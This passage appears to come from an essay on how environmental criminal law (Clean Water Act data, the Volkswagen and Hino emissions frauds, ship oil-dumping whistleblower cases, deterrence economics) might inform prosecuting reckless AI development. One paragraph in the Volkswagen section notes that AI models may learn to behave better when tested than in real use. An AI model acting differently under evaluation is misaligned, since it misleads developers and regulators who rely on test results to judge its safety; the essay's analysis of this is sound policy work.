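| Deception | Concealment during the offence, false records or a later cover-up | 545 | 63% |
| Operating outside the rules | No real effort to comply, such as never getting a permit | 287 | 33% |
| Serious harm | Actual harm, such as injuries, dead animals or a clean-up costing over $100,000, or a charge of endangerment | 144 | 17% |

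At least one feature was present for 96 per cent of the defendants, and two or more for 74 per cent. Serious harm was the rarest feature, even though Uhlmann counted every charge of endangerment as harm. Prosecutors charged only 21 of the 864 defendants (about 2 per cent) with knowing or negligent endangerment, the offences that most resemble a crime of reckless AI development.

The evidence that prosecutors mostly punish lying and persistence is weak on persistence, because Uhlmann's threshold was so low. A factory that breaks a limit on Monday and again on Tuesday counts as a repeat violator. He also had no comparison group, since prosecutors do not publish the cases they turn down and civil settlements rarely describe the conduct in detail. If most of the violations that ended in civil penalties also lasted more than a day, repetition would not explain why prosecutors chose the others.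 Uhlmann himself expects that many civil cases involve repetition and serious harm.

The evidence that lying influences charging decisions is stronger. In Uhlmann's experience, deceit usually leads the EPA to refer a violation for criminal enforcement, and he considers it the most important factor in a prosecutor's decision. Lies are also easier to explain to a jury than a breach of a pollution limit, as the diluted samples in the Hopkins case showed. However, his students worked mainly from documents written by prosecutors, who have an incentive to describe defendants as liars.

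Ozymy and Jarrell found charges of false statements in only 16 per cent of water cases, while half of Uhlmann's water defendants were involved in deception. Most of the gap probably arises because Ozymy and Jarrell counted charges, while Uhlmann counted conduct. A manager who dumps sludge at night through a hidden pipe is deceiving the regulator, but prosecutors may charge him only with the discharge.

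### What happens to the careless

Prosecutors sometimes charge people with negligence for deliberate acts. They charged 129 of Uhlmann's water defendants with negligence, but 62 of those had acted intentionally. Another 15 also faced charges of knowing crimes, and 21 had deceived someone. In one of Ozymy and Jarrell's cases, Glenn Cooper, who managed a public wastewater plant in Louisiana, told his employees to submit fraudulent water samples, and prosecutors charged all of them with a negligent violation.

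That leaves 31 people who seem to have been merely careless. Nineteen of them caused serious harm. Only 12 defendants had neither caused serious harm nor deceived anyone, and seven of those faced charges over a single day's ordinary negligence. Two of the seven were charged after an Ohio egg business's wash water exceeded its permit limits overnight. Uhlmann thinks civil penalties may suit such cases better.

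Prosecutors therefore charge carelessness, but mainly after it has done a lot of damage, as with the two supervisors on the Deepwater Horizon. These figures don't show how much of the pattern is due to leniency, because small accidents may never reach a criminal investigator, or prosecutors may doubt that a jury would convict.

Neither dataset has a category for recklessness, because the water statute has none. The plant manager who read the engineer's memo and took a chance on the valve could be anywhere among the 129. If prosecutors treated AI developers the same way, a company that acted recklessly but caused no harm would face little risk of prosecution, provided it had told the truth.

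### Volkswagen and Hino

The best-known emissions prosecution was entirely about lying. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. The software turned the emissions controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars released many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, according to *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of Michigan.

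In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies: conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty*. The conspiracy charge covered defrauding the government and customers as well as violating the Clean Air Act. The obstruction charge was for destroying documents, according to the ABA Journal's *Volkswagen agrees to pay $4.3B in penalties in emissions scandal*. Volkswagen paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties. It had already agreed to a $15.3 billion civil settlement to buy back or repair the cars.

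American prosecutors charged several individuals but could reach only a few of them. James Liang, an engineer who had helped to develop the software, pleaded guilty and received 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. Oliver Schmidt, who had run the company's environmental office in Michigan, received seven years and a $400,000 fine. Although Schmidt had not designed the software, his prison term was about twice as long as Liang's. He had learned what the software did and then helped to mislead regulators about it. Liang's cooperation with the investigation explains part of the difference.

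German courts have been much slower. In May 2025 a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers of fraud after a trial of almost four years. The former head of diesel development was sentenced to four and a half years in prison and another manager to two years and seven months. The other two received suspended sentences. The verdicts were open to appeal. Rhein-Zeitung's *Noch ein VW-Dieselprozess* (2026) reports that a fifth criminal trial, with six defendants, opened in the same city on 24 November 2026, more than eleven years after the scandal broke.

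Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, denies wrongdoing. American prosecutors charged him in 2018, but Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial began in September 2024 and collapsed within weeks, without a verdict, after he was hurt in an accident. Rhein-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal* (2026) reported just before the latest trial that the question of who was responsible was still not settled. Prosecutors found it far easier to convict the company and its engineers than its chief executive, even with an incriminating device in every car.

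Hino Motors, a truck maker owned by Toyota, is the recent parallel. Over more than a decade, it sold more than 105,000 vehicles and engines in the United States with misleading or invented emissions data. Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Claims Strong Enforcement. But the Data Tells a Different Story* reports that EPA testing uncovered the fraud. In January 2025 Hino agreed to plead guilty to a criminal conspiracy. The article describes $1.6 billion in fines and another $1 billion in forfeited profits, but the first figure seems to include the second. The criminal fine was about $522 million and the forfeiture about $1.1 billion, with a separate civil penalty of $525 million.

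AI developers face a situation similar to Volkswagen's, since models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. One important difference is that Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas a model may learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it. But if a developer's staff notice this and the company still publishes the test results as evidence that the model is safe, a prosecutor could ask what the company knew when it published them and leave aside the difficult question of how dangerous the model is.

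### Politics and staff

EPA investigators cannot prosecute cases themselves. They have to persuade the Justice Department or a regional US attorney to take them, so both the EPA and the prosecutors need the money and the will to pursue a case. In 1990 Congress provided for at least 200 EPA criminal investigators. Three decades later, Ozymy and Jarrell put the number at about 150 nationwide. They counted 62 water prosecutions in Louisiana over 37 years, one in Wisconsin and none in Maine. Differences in industry must explain some of that variation, and states also bring their own cases. But Wisconsin has many factories, so the number of prosecutions seems to depend partly on who is investigating.

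What prosecutors charge also changes over time. Water cases peaked at 50 in 1998 and began to decline after 2015. The figures for President Trump's second term are harder to interpret, partly because people mix civil and criminal cases.

| Measure | Type | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the EPA opened, fiscal 2025 | Criminal | 187 |
| Defendants charged, fiscal 2025 | Criminal | 156 |
| Cases that courts decided, fiscal 2025 | Criminal | 61, of which 75% began before the new administration |
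| Defendants newly charged with environmental crimes, January 2026 | Criminal | 10 |
| Enforcement cases the EPA concluded, fiscal 2025 | Civil | 2,127 |

The EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results for FY 2025* presents the year as a success, noting that 156 defendants were charged, the most since 2016. Inside Climate News objects that three-quarters of the cases closed that year were inherited. The Hino deal, for instance, was announced five days before Trump took office. This is a fair reason to deny the new administration the credit, but it doesn't prove that enforcement has weakened. Investigations take years, so any new administration's first results would largely be its predecessor's work, and this fiscal year began in October 2024, when Joe Biden was still president.

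More recent evidence suggests that prosecutions are declining. TRAC's *Environment Prosecutions for January 2026* (2026), which uses Justice Department records, counts 10 new defendants that month, the same as in December, and reports a fall of 41.9 per cent from a year earlier. Monthly numbers this small are erratic, and a single case in Houston accounted for four of the ten defendants. The loss of staff is probably a better guide to the next few years. According to Inside Climate News, over 4,000 people left the EPA during the new administration's first year, which cut its staff by 24 per cent, and the Justice Department's environment division lost a third of its lawyers. That leaves fewer people to handle the 187 cases that the EPA opened in fiscal 2025.

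### Who would bring an AI case?

Enforcing a law against reckless AI development would require a specialist investigative body, like the EPA's investigators for pollution. In the late 1970s, before the EPA had such investigators, it sent the Justice Department poorly investigated cases. An ordinary detective would struggle even more with the records of a training run than with evidence of pollution, and would need help from engineers whom developers can pay far more than a government can.

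Because there are so few frontier AI developers, a few dozen specialists could get to know every one in the country, whereas the EPA's 150 investigators have to cover factories, sewage plants and waste sites across a continent. But having so few possible defendants would also make enforcement more political. An administration that dislikes pollution cases can reduce their number, but some will still go ahead. With AI, an administration might end enforcement altogether by dropping a single case. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring charges, which is longer than a presidential term, so a later administration could sometimes revive a case if the investigators had preserved the evidence.

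The pollution record suggests that such a body would begin by prosecuting false statements. J.H. Baxter, a wood-treatment company in Oregon, evaporated hazardous wastewater for years, releasing toxic pollutants into the air across the street from people's homes. In 2025 a court fined the companies involved $1.5 million for the pollution. The president went to prison for 90 days after admitting that she had lied to state regulators about it. To convict an AI executive of making false statements, a prosecutor would have to prove what she said, that it was false and that she knew it was false. A charge of reckless engineering would require experts to persuade a jury that the risk was substantial and unjustified.

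However, a law against lying does not cover a developer that is honest but reckless. The chief executive who publishes a model's weights despite a 1 in 1,000 chance of an epidemic could announce that figure publicly without committing an offence of deception. A company might also avoid lying by saying very little, unless the law requires it to report its test results.

Hazardous waste prosecutions have relied less on deceit. Among defendants in Uhlmann's study, 39 per cent of those charged under the waste statute were involved in deception, compared with 63 per cent overall. Two-thirds of the waste defendants were operating outside the rules altogether, typically by storing or dumping waste without a permit. Prosecutors could charge them for lacking a required permit without proving that they had lied. An AI law that required a licence before training or release would give prosecutors a similar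 charge against a developer that went ahead without one. It would be less help against a company that got its licence honestly and then took a reckless risk that the licence did not forbid.

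## Whistleblowers as the source of proof

Knowledge and recklessness are facts about what somebody thought, so outsiders can rarely observe them. An inspector can measure zinc in wastewater without help, but it took Hopkins's own employees to describe how he had them throw away the bad samples. Documents can also prove knowledge, as they did against the managers of the Brunswick chemical plant, but investigators search much better when somebody has told them what to look for. Ship pollution cases show most clearly how much prosecutors depend on insiders, because the crew are usually the only witnesses. American law lets a court pay crew members for speaking up.

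### How a crew hides oil

Oil and water leak from a ship's machinery and collect in the bilge, the lowest part of the hull. Under MARPOL, the main international treaty on pollution from ships, engineers must run this bilge water through an oily water separator before pumping it into the sea. A sensor checks that the water contains no more than 15 parts per million of oil, and the engineers log each discharge in an oil record book. Crews can also unload the waste in port, but that is expensive. The Maritime Executive's *Coast Guard Investigates Possible "Magic Pipe" Case on MSC Poesia* points out that dumping it at sea has no immediate cost.

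A "magic pipe" is an improvised pipe or hose that carries the waste around the separator and overboard. Engineers can also get a false reading from the sensor by feeding it clean water. According to *MSC Shipmanagement Fined $1.75 Million Over Illegal Oily Waste Discharges* (Schuler, 2026), the crew of one container ship used both methods in 2024 and early 2025, first pumping oily water out through the sewage system and later running fresh water through the sensor while the oily water went overboard.

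The United States generally cannot prosecute a foreign ship for dumping oil on the high seas. But if the ship then enters an American port with a false record book, its operator and officers can be guilty of a felony under the Act to Prevent Pollution from Ships (APPS). Prosecutors must prove that the book is false and that the defendant knew it. By the time inspectors come aboard, the crew may have taken apart the pipe used to dump the oil and filled in the book neatly.

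### The third engineer's photographs

In February 2011 Coast Guard inspectors boarded the cargo ship Aquarosa in Baltimore. Salvador Lopez, the third engineer, handed them a note in broken English saying he had a secret to tell them. He had about 300 photographs on his phone, some of which showed the pipes rearranged at sea to bypass the separator.

Lopez's most useful document may have been a copy of the sounding log, where the crew recorded how much liquid each tank held. If a tank of oily waste is full one evening and half empty the next morning, the record book should show where the waste went. In *Government's Motion for Whistleblower Award* (2012), federal prosecutors called the log "critical proof" that the book was false. Lopez also told investigators where he had hidden other papers on the ship. Some of the crew confirmed his account and others did not, including one who had been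 told to lie, but the photographs and logs made denial pointless. The ship's owner and its operator pleaded guilty, and the chief engineer went to prison for three months.

APPS allows a court to give up to half the fine to a person whose information leads to a conviction. The two companies' fines came to $1.85 million, and the government asked the court to award Lopez the maximum, $925,000. In *United States v. Efploia Shipping Co., S.A.* (2016), the federal district court in Maryland gave him $550,000, roughly twenty years' pay at the $27,000 or so he had earned annually. The judge thought this was ample to encourage other sailors to come forward.

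Lopez's court-appointed lawyer obtained limited immunity for him before he continued to cooperate. Junior crew members often need immunity because they may have carried out the illegal orders themselves. An engineer who helped train a dangerous AI model might need it for the same reason.

### Princess Cruises

The largest case began in August 2013, when an engineer who had just joined the *Caribbean Princess* photographed a magic pipe that his colleagues had used to discharge about 4,227 gallons of oily waste off the English coast. He resigned when the ship reached Southampton and reported the discharge to the British coastguard agency, which passed his evidence to the American authorities.

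The senior engineers removed the pipe and ordered the crew to lie. The US Department of Justice's *Princess Cruise Lines To Pay Largest-Ever Criminal Penalty For Deliberate Vessel Pollution* describes a sham meeting at which the chief engineer pretended to investigate while holding up a sign that read "LA is listening". The control room had a recording device, and the engineers understood that head office in Los Angeles might hear them. But investigators had photographs from before and after the engineers removed the pipe, so the removal became evidence of a cover-up.

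Investigators found that the ship had been making illegal discharges since 2005 and that four other Princess ships had used related practices. Princess agreed to plead guilty to seven felonies. In April 2017 a judge imposed a $40 million penalty and awarded the engineer $1 million, according to the US Department of Justice's *Cruise Line Ordered To Pay $40 Million For Illegal Dumping*.

His evidence proved less about the managers on shore. Princess admitted that these managers had supervised the ship badly. The chief engineer had told his subordinates that his superior on shore would not want to pay for disposal in port. That suggests pressure to cut costs, but it doesn't show that the superior knew about the pipe.

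Prosecutors got further up the hierarchy in the case of the tanker *PS Dream*. In January 2023, two weeks before the ship reached New Orleans, a crew member sent the Coast Guard a video of oil trailing behind it. Another crew member provided a recording of an officer discussing the discharge. The captain had told senior managers that he had dumped the waste, according to the US Department of Justice's *Companies that Own and Operate Oil Tanker Plead Guilty to Environmental Crimes*. He received eight months in prison, and the two companies paid $2 million.

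A prosecutor of AI executives would need evidence of what those executives knew. An engineer may see a model fail a safety test, but often only someone who attends the right meetings will know whether the chief executive heard about it.

### How many cases start with an informant?

*Whistleblower Detection Credited in 76% of Last 100 APPS Cases* (Whistleblower Network News, 2018) reports that the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto examined court records for 100 APPS prosecutions from 1993 to 2017 and credited whistleblowers with 76 of them. The firm specialises in whistleblower cases, so it has an interest in a high number. *Whistleblower Awards* (Maritime Professional, 2012) cites a lower Justice Department figure of over 50 per cent for prosecutions involving oily water separators. *Reliance on whistleblowers weighs on US vessel pollution cases* (Raanan, 2022) reports that the Coast Guard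 would not give a number when a reporter asked.

The figures may differ partly because a sailor who only answers an inspector's questions truthfully may or may not be counted as a whistleblower. Even by the lower figure, informants started most of the cases. Neither figure shows how much dumping goes undetected. In the *Aquarosa* case, prosecutors said that thousands of seafarers a year take part in illegal conduct or know about it, but that only "a tiny minority" act.

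By the law firm's count, 206 people shared more than $33 million, or about $160,000 each. Individual cases vary widely.

| Case | What informants supplied | Penalty | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Aquarosa* | Photographs, tank records, a notebook | $1.85 million in fines | $550,000 |
| Princess | Photographs of the bypass pipe | $40 million | $1 million |
| Bernhard Schulte | A report of illegal waste transfers and later help | $1.75 million | $300,000 |
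| *PS Dream* | Videos and a recording | $2 million | Up to $500,000 available |

In the third case, *United States of America v. Bernhard Schulte Shipmanagement (Singapore) Pte Ltd* (2020), the government asked the court to award the informant $500,000. The judge reduced the amount because the informant did not have to share it, and because sole informants in earlier cases had mostly received less.

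### Thirty days to complain

Most American pollution statutes offer informants much less. The Clean Water Act, the Clean Air Act and the federal hazardous waste law forbid employers to dismiss or punish workers for reporting violations. But a worker who suffers retaliation has only 30 days to recognise that he has a legal claim and file it with the Department of Labor, while nuclear workers have 180 days.

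A worker who wins a retaliation case can get his job back, with lost pay and compensation. These remedies may roughly restore what he had before he reported, but they give him no reason to take the risk. They also do little for someone whose whole industry refuses to hire him. Complaint figures would understate the problem, because workers who miss the deadline or never dare to report may not appear in them.

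Some environmental laws offer rewards. The Refuse Act offers informers half the fine, but its fines are usually modest. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA pay them up to $10,000, and the Clean Water Act's main criminal provisions offer nothing. Iwasaki (2025) writes in *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* that no country has a general reward scheme for reporting environmental violations. American securities law is more generous. An informant whose original information leads to a successful case can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) collects.

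### Do rewards do harm?

Shipowners' lawyers worry that rewards encourage people to invent violations. George Chalos, a maritime lawyer, asked in Raanan's article how many reports come from "greed, or vindictiveness". Stephen Kohn, a partner at the law firm that counted the cases, replies that no court has punished an informant for inaccurate information in any reported case. This is weak evidence that false reports are rare, since prosecutors can quietly drop them.

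APPS pays whistleblowers only after a conviction, so an invented story earns nothing unless it survives an investigation. Iwasaki cites a 2021 review by Theo Nyreröd and Giancarlo Spagnolo, which found little sign of false claims under well-designed American reward programmes. Innocent companies can still suffer, because an investigation may delay a ship for weeks and the owner may never recover the cost. Defence lawyers can also use the prospect of a reward to attack a witness's credibility. A jury may doubt a witness who gets paid only if it convicts, though it has less reason to doubt a photograph or a tank log.

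A more serious problem is that rewards can encourage sailors to delay reporting. A sailor may earn half the fine after photographing the dumping for months, but earns nothing for stopping it on the first day. Lopez joined the *Aquarosa* in June 2010 and reported the dumping eight months later, after stops in several other countries. Efploia, the ship's operator, objected that he could have told the company or another country's authorities sooner, but the judge did not find the delay unreasonable and approved the reward.

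Such delay could do much more harm with AI, because nobody can recall a model's weights once a company publishes them. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by cutting awards for people who wait too long and by paying for reports that prevent a crime. The SEC already considers delay. In a 2026 award order, it departed from its staff's recommendation after finding that an informant had waited unreasonably long, though the person still received about $1 million.

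Critics also fear that employees will bypass managers who could have fixed the problem. Iwasaki tested this by asking American adults to imagine working for a carmaker whose cars illegally emitted harmful gases. Participants could report the emissions inside the company immediately or spend up to a month gathering evidence for the authorities. Iwasaki also measured how much participants cared about other people's welfare and divided them into "prosocial" and "individualistic" groups.

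| | Prosocial | Individualistic |
|---|---|---|
| Would probably report internally | 87% | 72.7% |
| Would probably report to the authorities | 80.6% | 63.6% |
| Would always report internally, even if it cost them a reward | 61.1% | 45.5% |

Among those who would not go to the authorities for free, 73 per cent said they would for $200,000. Iwasaki concludes that moderate rewards encourage outside reports without discouraging internal ones much. The last row of the table seems less reassuring, since almost four in ten of even the prosocial group would not report internally if the reward were large enough. People also tend to describe themselves as braver in a survey than they are at work.

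How much that matters depends on whether internal reporting works. The chief engineer who had organised the dumping was in the room when the *Aquarosa*'s lawyers first interviewed Lopez. Prosecutors argued that Lopez had little reason to think the company was unaware of the dumping or would believe him over its senior engineers. An AI company with an independent safety committee might deserve more trust, and the law could require its employees to report internally first, except when they can't do so safely. Without that exception, the rule would give a dishonest manager time to delete the evidence.

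### What protects AI company staff

California's SB 53, whose publishing and reporting duties took effect in January 2026, also protects some whistleblowers. Covered employees of a frontier developer may tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Broadly, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The developer may not punish employees for making these reports or use a contract to prevent them.

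The clause covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester qualifies, but an engineer on another team who notices altered test results may not. California's general whistleblower law would still protect that engineer for reporting a suspected crime, so the narrower clause matters most when something is dangerous but legal. If reckless AI development became a crime, the general law would protect many more of the people who could prove it.

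Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter. This requirement could be as useful to a prosecutor as the protection from retaliation, because a director who has received a written warning about a particular model will find it hard to claim later that they were never told of the risk.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security vulnerabilities or a developer's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI. Those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive twice their lost pay, and employers could not use private arbitration to keep them out of court. The bill does not appear to have become law by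 December 2026, and it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The European Union's general whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, and all of them may report to the authorities without telling the company first. If a whistleblower suffers harm after reporting, the employer has to prove that the harm was not retaliation. The directive protects people who go public only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

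None of these three measures offers a reward. Copying the ship model would not necessarily help, because half of SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is less than some senior AI researchers earn in a year. They may also own shares in the company they would report. Half of a large European fine, which can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, would be a much stronger incentive. For now, to get a reward, an AI employee would probably need to show that the company had also broken another law that offers one, for example by lying to investors about its safety tests.

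### Warnings and evidence

In the autumn of 2026, two people left frontier developers and publicly criticized them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon also said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

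Such warnings may persuade lawmakers that a new criminal offense is needed, but they would do little to help convict anyone of it, because a prosecutor has to connect a particular person's state of mind to a particular decision. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What an insider provides | What it could help to prove |
|---|---|
| A statement that AI might cause extinction | That people in the industry took the risk seriously |
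| A statement that the company puts speed before safety | A possible motive |
| A test showing that one model could help a novice make a pathogen | That this model was dangerous |
| An email sending that result to the chief executive before release | That she was aware of the risk |
| Her reply telling staff to release the model without the planned safeguards | That she consciously disregarded it |
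| A published report that contradicts the test | A false statement, if its author knew the result |

General warnings have some value in court, because an executive who has heard many of them will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen a danger. But she could reply that experts disagree about extinction and that her company's tests had found this model safe. Both SB 53 and Grassley's bill protect someone who reports a danger only if the danger is specific, and Coxon's warning, as the newsletter summarises it, might not qualify. SB 53's clause also does not cover statements to the press.

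A prosecutor would be more interested in Robinson's former job than in the word "broken". Someone who oversees safety reports can compare the drafts and test results with what the company publishes, much as prosecutors used the *Aquarosa*'s tank log to show that its record book was false. An investigator would therefore learn more from asking Robinson which tests OpenAI ran and who saw the results than from asking for an opinion of its culture. The comparison with the *Aquarosa* does not suggest that OpenAI published anything false.

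In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (8 October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to quit. Those who do can still testify about what they saw, and leaving may make them more willing to talk. But they will not witness the company's decision on whether to release its next model, and the colleagues who remain may be less inclined to keep a copy of the test results.

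## Does the threat of prosecution change behaviour?

Lawmakers hope that the prospect of conviction will stop people from committing crimes. Economists call this general deterrence, as opposed to specific deterrence, which is the effect of a punishment on the offender who receives it. A law against reckless AI development would have to rely mainly on general deterrence, because punishing a developer after a catastrophe would be too late to prevent it.

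### The price of a $5 billion shortcut

Whether a punishment deters depends on how certain it is, how severe it is and how quickly it follows the offence. The simplest theory combines certainty and severity in one formula:

expected penalty = probability of punishment × size of punishment

Economic theory predicts that a company will obey the law when it would gain less by breaking it than the expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the probability of receiving it. *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack 2007), a review for the EPA, traces this theory to the economist Gary Becker in 1968. The Regulatory Review's *Environmental Enforcement* (2012) adds that the relevant probability is the one the company perceives. A law therefore won't deter companies that expect prosecutors never to use it.

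Suppose a frontier developer could earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model three months early, without finishing the safety tests that the law requires. The chief executive thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a court will convict the company. The fine would have to be $100 billion ($5 billion divided by 0.05) to cancel out the gain.

| Chance of conviction | Fine that cancels out a $5 billion gain |
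|---|---|
| 1% | $500 billion |
| 5% | $100 billion |
| 25% | $20 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion |
| 100% | $5 billion |

No court is likely to impose a fine of $100 billion. BP's criminal case over the Deepwater Horizon cost it $4 billion, and a 5 per cent chance of paying that much is an expected cost of only $200 million. American judges can generally fine a company up to twice what it gained from a crime, which here would be $10 billion. Under that limit, releasing early would still be profitable unless the chance of conviction was at least 50 per cent. A fine of 5 per cent of worldwide turnover, the benchmark for serious offences in Europe's pollution directive, would reach $100 billion only for a company with a turnover of at least $2 trillion a year.

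A company also can't lose more than it has, so a fine of $100 billion deters a developer worth $40 billion no more than a fine of $40 billion would. Some evidence suggests that polluters respond to this limit. Shimshack's review cites a study of about 2,000 chemical plants in which subsidiaries released more toxic pollution than other plants did, possibly because the law shields a parent company from a subsidiary's debts.

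Delay weakens the threat further. A company that can earn 10 per cent a year on its money needs to set aside only about $47 billion today to pay a $100 billion fine in eight years. Cases can take that long. The latest Volkswagen trial opened more than eleven years after the emissions scandal broke. By then the executives who made the decision may have left, and their successors would have to deal with the fine.

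Prison avoids some of these problems. A company can use a bonus to reimburse an executive for a fine, but nobody else can serve her sentence. She also gains much less than the company does. If the early release adds $20 million to the value of her shares, a 5 per cent chance of five years in prison should deter her unless she would agree to serve five years for $400 million. Many people who are already rich would refuse, because the extra money would change their lives less than five years in prison would.

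This calculation assumes that the executive is as likely to be convicted as her company, but the Deepwater Horizon and Volkswagen cases suggest that her chance would be much lower. If it were 1 per cent, the threat of a five-year sentence would amount to an expected 18 days in prison. Courts have also been more lenient than five years, as prison time averaged about 21 months in total per federal water pollution case in which anyone went to prison.

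Under the formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling the punishment. Legislators may be tempted to rely on severity because raising a maximum sentence costs almost nothing, while more inspectors cost money. Criminologists generally think certainty matters more. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, cites two papers that found the opposite, and notes that earlier field research on regulation had never formally compared certainty with severity.

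### Small fines at paper mills

Most of what economists know about deterring polluters concerns inspections and civil fines. Gray and Shimshack (2011) reviewed this research, most of it American, in *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement*. They concluded that enforcement substantially reduces later violations, both at the company that regulators target and at others. It also reduces pollution, which is important because a company could have fewer recorded violations without polluting less. According to The Regulatory Review's summary, even companies that were already within their limits cut their emissions further.

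In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) estimated how each kind of enforcement affected later violations at 217 large American pulp and paper mills. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, and the study used records from 1988 to 1996. Nearly half of the mills broke a limit at least once during that period, although only about 2 per cent were in violation in an average month.

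| Action by the regulator | Number | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Civil fine | 24 | 64% fewer violations across the state in the next year, 27% fewer in the year after |
| Formal order or notice without a fine | 44 | None detected |
| Inspection | 2,132 | A smaller reduction than from a fine, which soon faded |

The 64 per cent applies to every mill in the state. The extra effect on the fined mill raises the total only to 67 per cent, and that difference could be due to chance. Mills seem to have responded almost as much to another mill's fine as to their own. Earlier studies measured only the effect on the punished plant, so they probably missed most of the benefit.

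This effect is surprisingly large for such small penalties. The average fine was $48,000, and regulators imposed about one for every 18 violations, so the expected fine per violation was roughly $2,700. A large mill could probably save more than that by putting off maintenance. Shimshack and Ward suggest that a fine may also bring bad publicity and harm a mill's relationship with the regulator. The mills would deal with the same officials for years, and they may have expected heavier fines if they offended again.

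Whether there was a fine mattered much more than its size. Shimshack and Ward estimate that a fine 1 per cent larger reduced violations by about 0.11 per cent, which implies that doubling a fine would reduce them by only about 7 per cent. The fines came fairly quickly, on average a little over five months after the violation.

The estimates rest on 24 fines, imposed by eight of the 23 authorities in the sample, so they are less secure than they look. The apparent effect in the second year could be chance. The mills also reported their own discharges, so they might have responded to fines by hiding violations. Shimshack and Ward checked for this by comparing reports made with an inspector present to the other reports, and found no significant difference.

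The study also argues that mills had good reason to report honestly, because employees who falsify a report can go to prison. If so, criminal law helped the civil fines work, even though nobody in the study was prosecuted for the pollution itself. The threat does not always work, however, as Robert Hopkins had his staff throw away bad samples.

### Enforcement goes where the trouble is

Regulators concentrate inspections and penalties on companies they suspect, so the most heavily inspected plants are often the worst polluters. Simply comparing these plants with others could therefore make it look as if inspections cause pollution.

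In a simple analysis of the paper mill data, mills that had received a formal order in the past year were significantly more likely to break their limits than mills that had not. Most of this difference disappeared when Shimshack and Ward accounted for how often each mill usually got into trouble, and the rest was small enough to be chance.

Shimshack and Ward also had to correct for the fact that an official might visit a mill because it seemed to be having a bad month. To do this, they used the number of inspections at other mills in the same area. If the whole agency is busier than usual, a mill may get an extra visit for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour.

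Regulators may impose a fine after an unusually bad period, when violations might have fallen anyway. In this study, bad spells at a mill tended to last no more than about three months, while the average fine took over five months to arrive. This delay makes it less likely that violations fell simply because a bad spell had ended, but only an experiment in which regulators chose at random whom to fine could rule that out.

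Prosecutions are harder to study because they are rare and prosecutors usually choose cases that involve lying or repeated violations. There may be no similar company that escaped prosecution to serve as a comparison. Stricter enforcement can also raise the crime figures, because investigators who look harder find more crime. Even a high detection rate can mislead, because it covers only the offences police know about. Ecornet's *Environmental Offences 2024* reports that German police cleared up between 56 and 61 per cent of known environmental offences every year from 2013 to 2024. In 2024, 43 per cent of the known cases concerned animal protection. A case counts as cleared up when police find a suspect, even if nobody is convicted.

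### The thinner evidence on prosecution

In a 2007 review, Shimshack treated the general deterrent effect of enforcement as well established, but wrote that research had suggested, not conclusively demonstrated, that criminal cases affect compliance differently from fines or inspections. More recent work has not necessarily filled this gap. Earnhart and Jacobson (2025), for example, studied how the deterrent effect of regulatory enforcement differs between private and government-owned facilities.

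The most direct evidence comes from Germany. *Environmental Crime and Punishment* (Almer and Goeschl, 2010) analysed how environmental crime there responded to criminal enforcement over time, and found that criminal sanctions do deter. Standing trial was one of the strongest deterrents, rather than the probability of conviction or the size of the fine. *The Sopranos redux* (Almer and Goeschl, 2015) examined illegal waste disposal in 44 counties of the state of Baden-Württemberg from 1995 to 2005, and again found that more intensive enforcement led to less crime overall.

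The finding about trials is plausible, because a defendant suffers publicity, legal bills and anxiety before the verdict. If the same holds for AI executives, prosecuting them might deter others even if convictions were rare. But illegal waste disposal is common enough for researchers to count it county by county, and reckless AI releases will be too rare to study that way.

The criminologist Sally Simpson and colleagues (2013) asked 161 people, most of them regularly involved in their companies' environmental decisions, to read one or two short stories about a manager who breaks the law and estimate the chance that they would do the same. The manager either releases toxins into a local waterway at levels far above those permitted or ignores an order from an environmental agency. The researchers varied details such as the company's finances and whether a superior had requested the offence.

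In 82 per cent of responses to the toxic release, participants said there was no chance at all, compared with 58 per cent for the ignored order. Participants who expected legal trouble were less willing to offend. Each one-unit rise on a scale of personal legal risk, which combined how likely and how serious the consequences would be, was associated with 43 per cent lower odds of offending. That would reduce a manager's chance of offending from 30 per cent to about 20 per cent. For informal consequences, such as losing a job or the respect of colleagues, the corresponding fall in the odds was 51 per cent.

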